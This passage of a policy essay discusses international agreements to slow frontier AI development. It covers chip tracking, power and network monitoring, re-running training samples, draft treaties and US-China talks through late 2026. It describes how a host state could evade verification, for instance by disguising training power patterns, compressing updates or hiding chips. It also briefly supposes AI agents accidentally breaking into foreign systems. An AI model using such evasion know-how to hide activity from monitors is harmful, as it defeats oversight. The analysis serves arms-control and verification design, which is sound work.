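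Another objection is that export controls might fail while the US is going slowly. The last row of the table shows the effect of a smaller US advantage. It uses an older estimate from the AI Futures Project's *Why America wins*, which put the US share of advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. Some of the difference between that ratio and nine to one may come from how people count chips, so the starting point is also uncertain.

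Parrack also asks what would happen if the US lost its lead by accident. Parrack estimates that an American company that fell three months behind a single Chinese rival could lift its cap and catch up in a little over three months. Catching up with a combined national project would take more than a year, which might be too late if the project's AI models were already improving one another quickly. The US also might not notice in time that it had fallen behind, since outsiders can see a Chinese company's released models but not its internal ones.

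#### Whether slowing the leader slows the followers

Lifland and colleagues think a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Seth (2026) reported in July, in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals were closing the gap.

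Suppose 40% of China's progress depends on copying, and the US halves its own pace. (Both figures are invented.) China's pace would fall by 20%, and it would close a six-month gap in 20 months, instead of the 12 it would take if none of its progress depended on copying.

Nobody knows what percentage of each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models, and *America First* proposes measuring it. It also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while keeping more of their internal progress, which would preserve their lead. That would reduce copying, but outsiders would know least about the most capable models, which is close to the opposite of what most pacing proposals call for.

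Even the favourable cases provide less than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. He sees an early pause partly as a way to show China that the US is serious about a deal. If China refused, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

### What a treaty verifier has to establish

Inside one country, an auditor can compare a company's job records with its cloud bills, and a regulator can question the staff under oath. A foreign verifier can't count on either, because the host government could help falsify the bills and punish anyone who talked. The verifier needs evidence that a government can't easily fake, but the host will refuse any method that exposes its model weights or algorithms.

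*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into locating chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that model evaluation results are authentic. It uses pretraining compute as a proxy for danger because the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to base a treaty on safety cases. Checking an evaluation includes confirming that the tested model is the one in use, since a country could otherwise declare a harmless model and run another.

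#### Finding the chips

Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips. A treaty could require each factory to record every chip's serial number and every owner to report where the chip is, and inspectors could then check a random sample. If 1% of a million listed chips have gone missing, inspectors who look for 300 have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is gone. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the 10,000 missing chips would take more than nine months to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so annual inspections might come too late.

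A list can't reveal chips that were never on it, such as those smuggled before the treaty or made in an undeclared factory. Electricity use can help reveal large sites. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, and a satellite can photograph the substations and cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to detect because it needs only 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

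#### Recognising a large training run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can monitor how they are used without reading the code. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so their electricity use follows a regular pattern, whereas the electricity used to serve customers rises and falls with demand during the day. A host could disguise training by running useless calculations to smooth or vary the power use, though it would have to pay for them.

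Network limits are harder to evade. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates, so inspectors could divide a data centre into small groups of chips and restrict the connections between them. Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters, each update is one terabyte, and the connection between groups carries one gigabit a second. One exchange would take 8,000 seconds, and 10,000 exchanges would take two and a half years. The same connection could carry about 20 million words of customers' text a second, so the limit would hardly affect ordinary service.

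However, if engineers learn to compress the updates a hundredfold, the exchanges take only nine days. Reinforcement learning also complicates verification because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. A verifier who watched only for pretraining would miss the kind of training that produced o1 and o3 from a base model like GPT-4o's.

The most direct check is to repeat some of the training. The host saves copies of the weights at regular points and registers a hash of each, so that any later change can be detected. The verifier randomly selects stretches of training between one saved copy and the next, repeats the calculations, and compares the results with the saved copies. If the host lied about 2% of the stretches, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The two sides could do this on a sealed machine that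 both have inspected and that reports only whether the results match.

The same method can show which model is in use. The verifier takes a sample of the host system's answers and checks that the declared weights produce them. But two runs of the same model can differ slightly, for instance because the chips add numbers in a different order. If the verifier allows for those differences, a cheating host can hide small changes among them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines ways to control this variation. It also covers how to account for compute when chips repeat the same operations, because a host could run a job once, report it twice and use the spare chip time for something else.

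#### Chips that report on themselves

A chip with a protected area can certify what code it ran, and it can also help show roughly where it is. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a trusted computer within five milliseconds, including the signal's travel both ways, must be within 500 kilometres of it. This check could show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in.

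The US and China would each suspect the other's hardware. China would worry that an American chip contained a backdoor, and the US would worry that Chinese engineers had opened the chip and extracted its signing key. Separate monitoring devices, designed jointly and attached to existing chips, would avoid some of this suspicion without requiring a new generation of chips.

#### People who talk

Whistleblowers and spies can find secret sites that no instrument monitors. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each has a 1% chance per year of telling somebody outside. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 87%. With 20 people, it drops to 18%. As AI agents take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so this method may get weaker when it matters most. Whistleblowing also works less well where the state can threaten a whistleblower's family. *Verifying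 International Agreements on AI* suggests protections against this.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Declared chips that disappear | Chips missing from the list, and what any chip is doing | Could start soon for new chips; old ones need a census |
| Data-centre inspection | Extra or missing machines and forbidden connections | Sites the inspectors don't know about | Inspectors can begin once the host agrees |
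| Power and network monitoring | Large pretraining runs and, from satellites, large hidden sites | Reinforcement learning, disguised work and small sites | Meters exist; nobody has shown that they defeat a determined state |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of work and undeclared models | Work on undeclared chips | Possible in a laboratory; needs trusted machines and long-term storage |
| Hardware features | Forbidden code and chips in the wrong region | Older chips and physical tampering | Partial; secure versions need years of design and replacement |
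| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects and false records | Small, loyal teams | Available now, with unpredictable results |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these kinds of evidence in six layers, so that one method can cover another's weakness. If three methods each miss half of all violations, and their failures are unrelated, all three miss only one violation in eight. But failures can easily be related. For example, a secret data centre evades inspection, network monitors, re-running and the hardware features at once, because all four work only on chips that the verifier can reach. Detecting it then depends entirely on chip records, satellites and people.

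### A draft treaty for a halt

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Existing AI applications could continue.

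These numbers are fairly well matched. At the chip speed used above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group small enough to escape the rule is too slow to break the training limit by itself. Someone could link many small groups, but the network traffic this requires would slow the run down.

Research is harder to verify. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, then in four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today, which is close to the frontier. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. A few people with a few chips can begin work on a new algorithm, so enforcing this ban depends mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but warn that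 new training methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist.

Because the draft calls for a halt, it avoids some of the difficulty of staged pacing. Inspectors only have to confirm that nobody is doing large training runs, not judge whether a particular model is safe enough for the next stage. That judgement would come later, when the parties wanted to lift the ban.

### Plan A

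The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as the centrepiece of a scenario called AI 2040. The group asks the US and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly and openly, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

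*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal that would begin with the US and China and later include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. The initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $20 million to $200 million for a $20 billion site. This is small compared with the value of the progress lost in a slowdown.

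Plan A also tries to deter cheating. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the chips the other had installed since signing it. One method is a kill switch that the rival controls. Another is to build the new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. This makes sense as a deterrent, but a kill switch is a target for hackers, and either government might be tempted to use it in an unrelated crisis.

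The plan's supporters think a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up, because about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries can declare. Whether they are right depends on how much the open projects slow down. If the world had 20 million chips, the other 1% would be 200,000, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. California's law uses that threshold to define a frontier model, so the secret project could build a capable model. It would still fall behind if the open projects used 15% of the declared compute for capabilities research, because by the square-root rule they would progress nearly four times as fast. If they used only 2%, they would progress 1.4 times as fast, and if they stopped completely, the secret project would eventually overtake them.

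A stricter slowdown therefore needs better verification. Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips than MIRI's draft can, though publishing all the algorithms would give new ideas to any secret project. Companies would also have to disclose the kind of secrets that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Lifland would accept either kind of deal.

Neither plan could start immediately. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a faster start, in which a US president decides to act and negotiators spend two to four weeks on an interim deal. The deal would restrict data centres above a certain size and give negotiators about three months to work out a better one. Large data centres are the easiest to find, and a secret project would have little time to make progress, so fairly crude verification might be enough for those three months.

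### What governments have done

As of early December 2026, no government had agreed to limit its AI development. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

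US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

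A hotline would be useful if American AI agents broke into Chinese systems by accident, because a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. It wouldn't verify anything, since each side would report only what it chose to. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and having national AI institutes build the technical capacity for them. That seems a realistic next step, because the two countries could test a monitoring device together without committing to a slowdown.

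Britain wants a wider agreement. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
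- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute had told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

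The British proposal is mainly about how companies behave. Its guardrails include independent checks on developers, but they don't limit compute or training, or give one country a way to check another. They could still produce common standards for evaluations, which a pacing agreement would need. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the support of the US and China, and neither has much reason to let Britain write rules for its companies.

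### Whether verification is good enough to rely on

The 2026 employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, acknowledges that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. A year earlier, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that most of the technology it described still had to be built or stress-tested. Amodei wants governments to attempt global coordination "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

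The case against relying on verification is strongest where a small violation could bring a large advantage. A country that hides ten missiles in violation of a treaty gains ten missiles, but if it hides enough chips to automate AI research, its gains could grow month by month. Its rivals might learn about the violation only after they could no longer respond. A country that complied would also have slowed its own development, so a treaty with poor verification could leave it worse off than no treaty.

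Verification has to catch a dangerous violation early enough for the other side to react, but it doesn't have to catch every violation. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles while relying mostly on satellites to check compliance, and they agreed to intrusive inspections only in 1987. They could rely on satellites because missile silos are large and slow to build. Frontier data centres are also large and slow to build, but algorithms are not.

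Some pacing rules would be much easier to verify across borders than others. The parties could probably begin verifying a limit on the largest pretraining runs with satellites, inspectors and network limits, provided the limit lasted months and they used that time to build better verification methods. A waiting period would be much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to know what a country's researchers were doing with a model they already had, and a few hundred hidden chips might be enough to run it.
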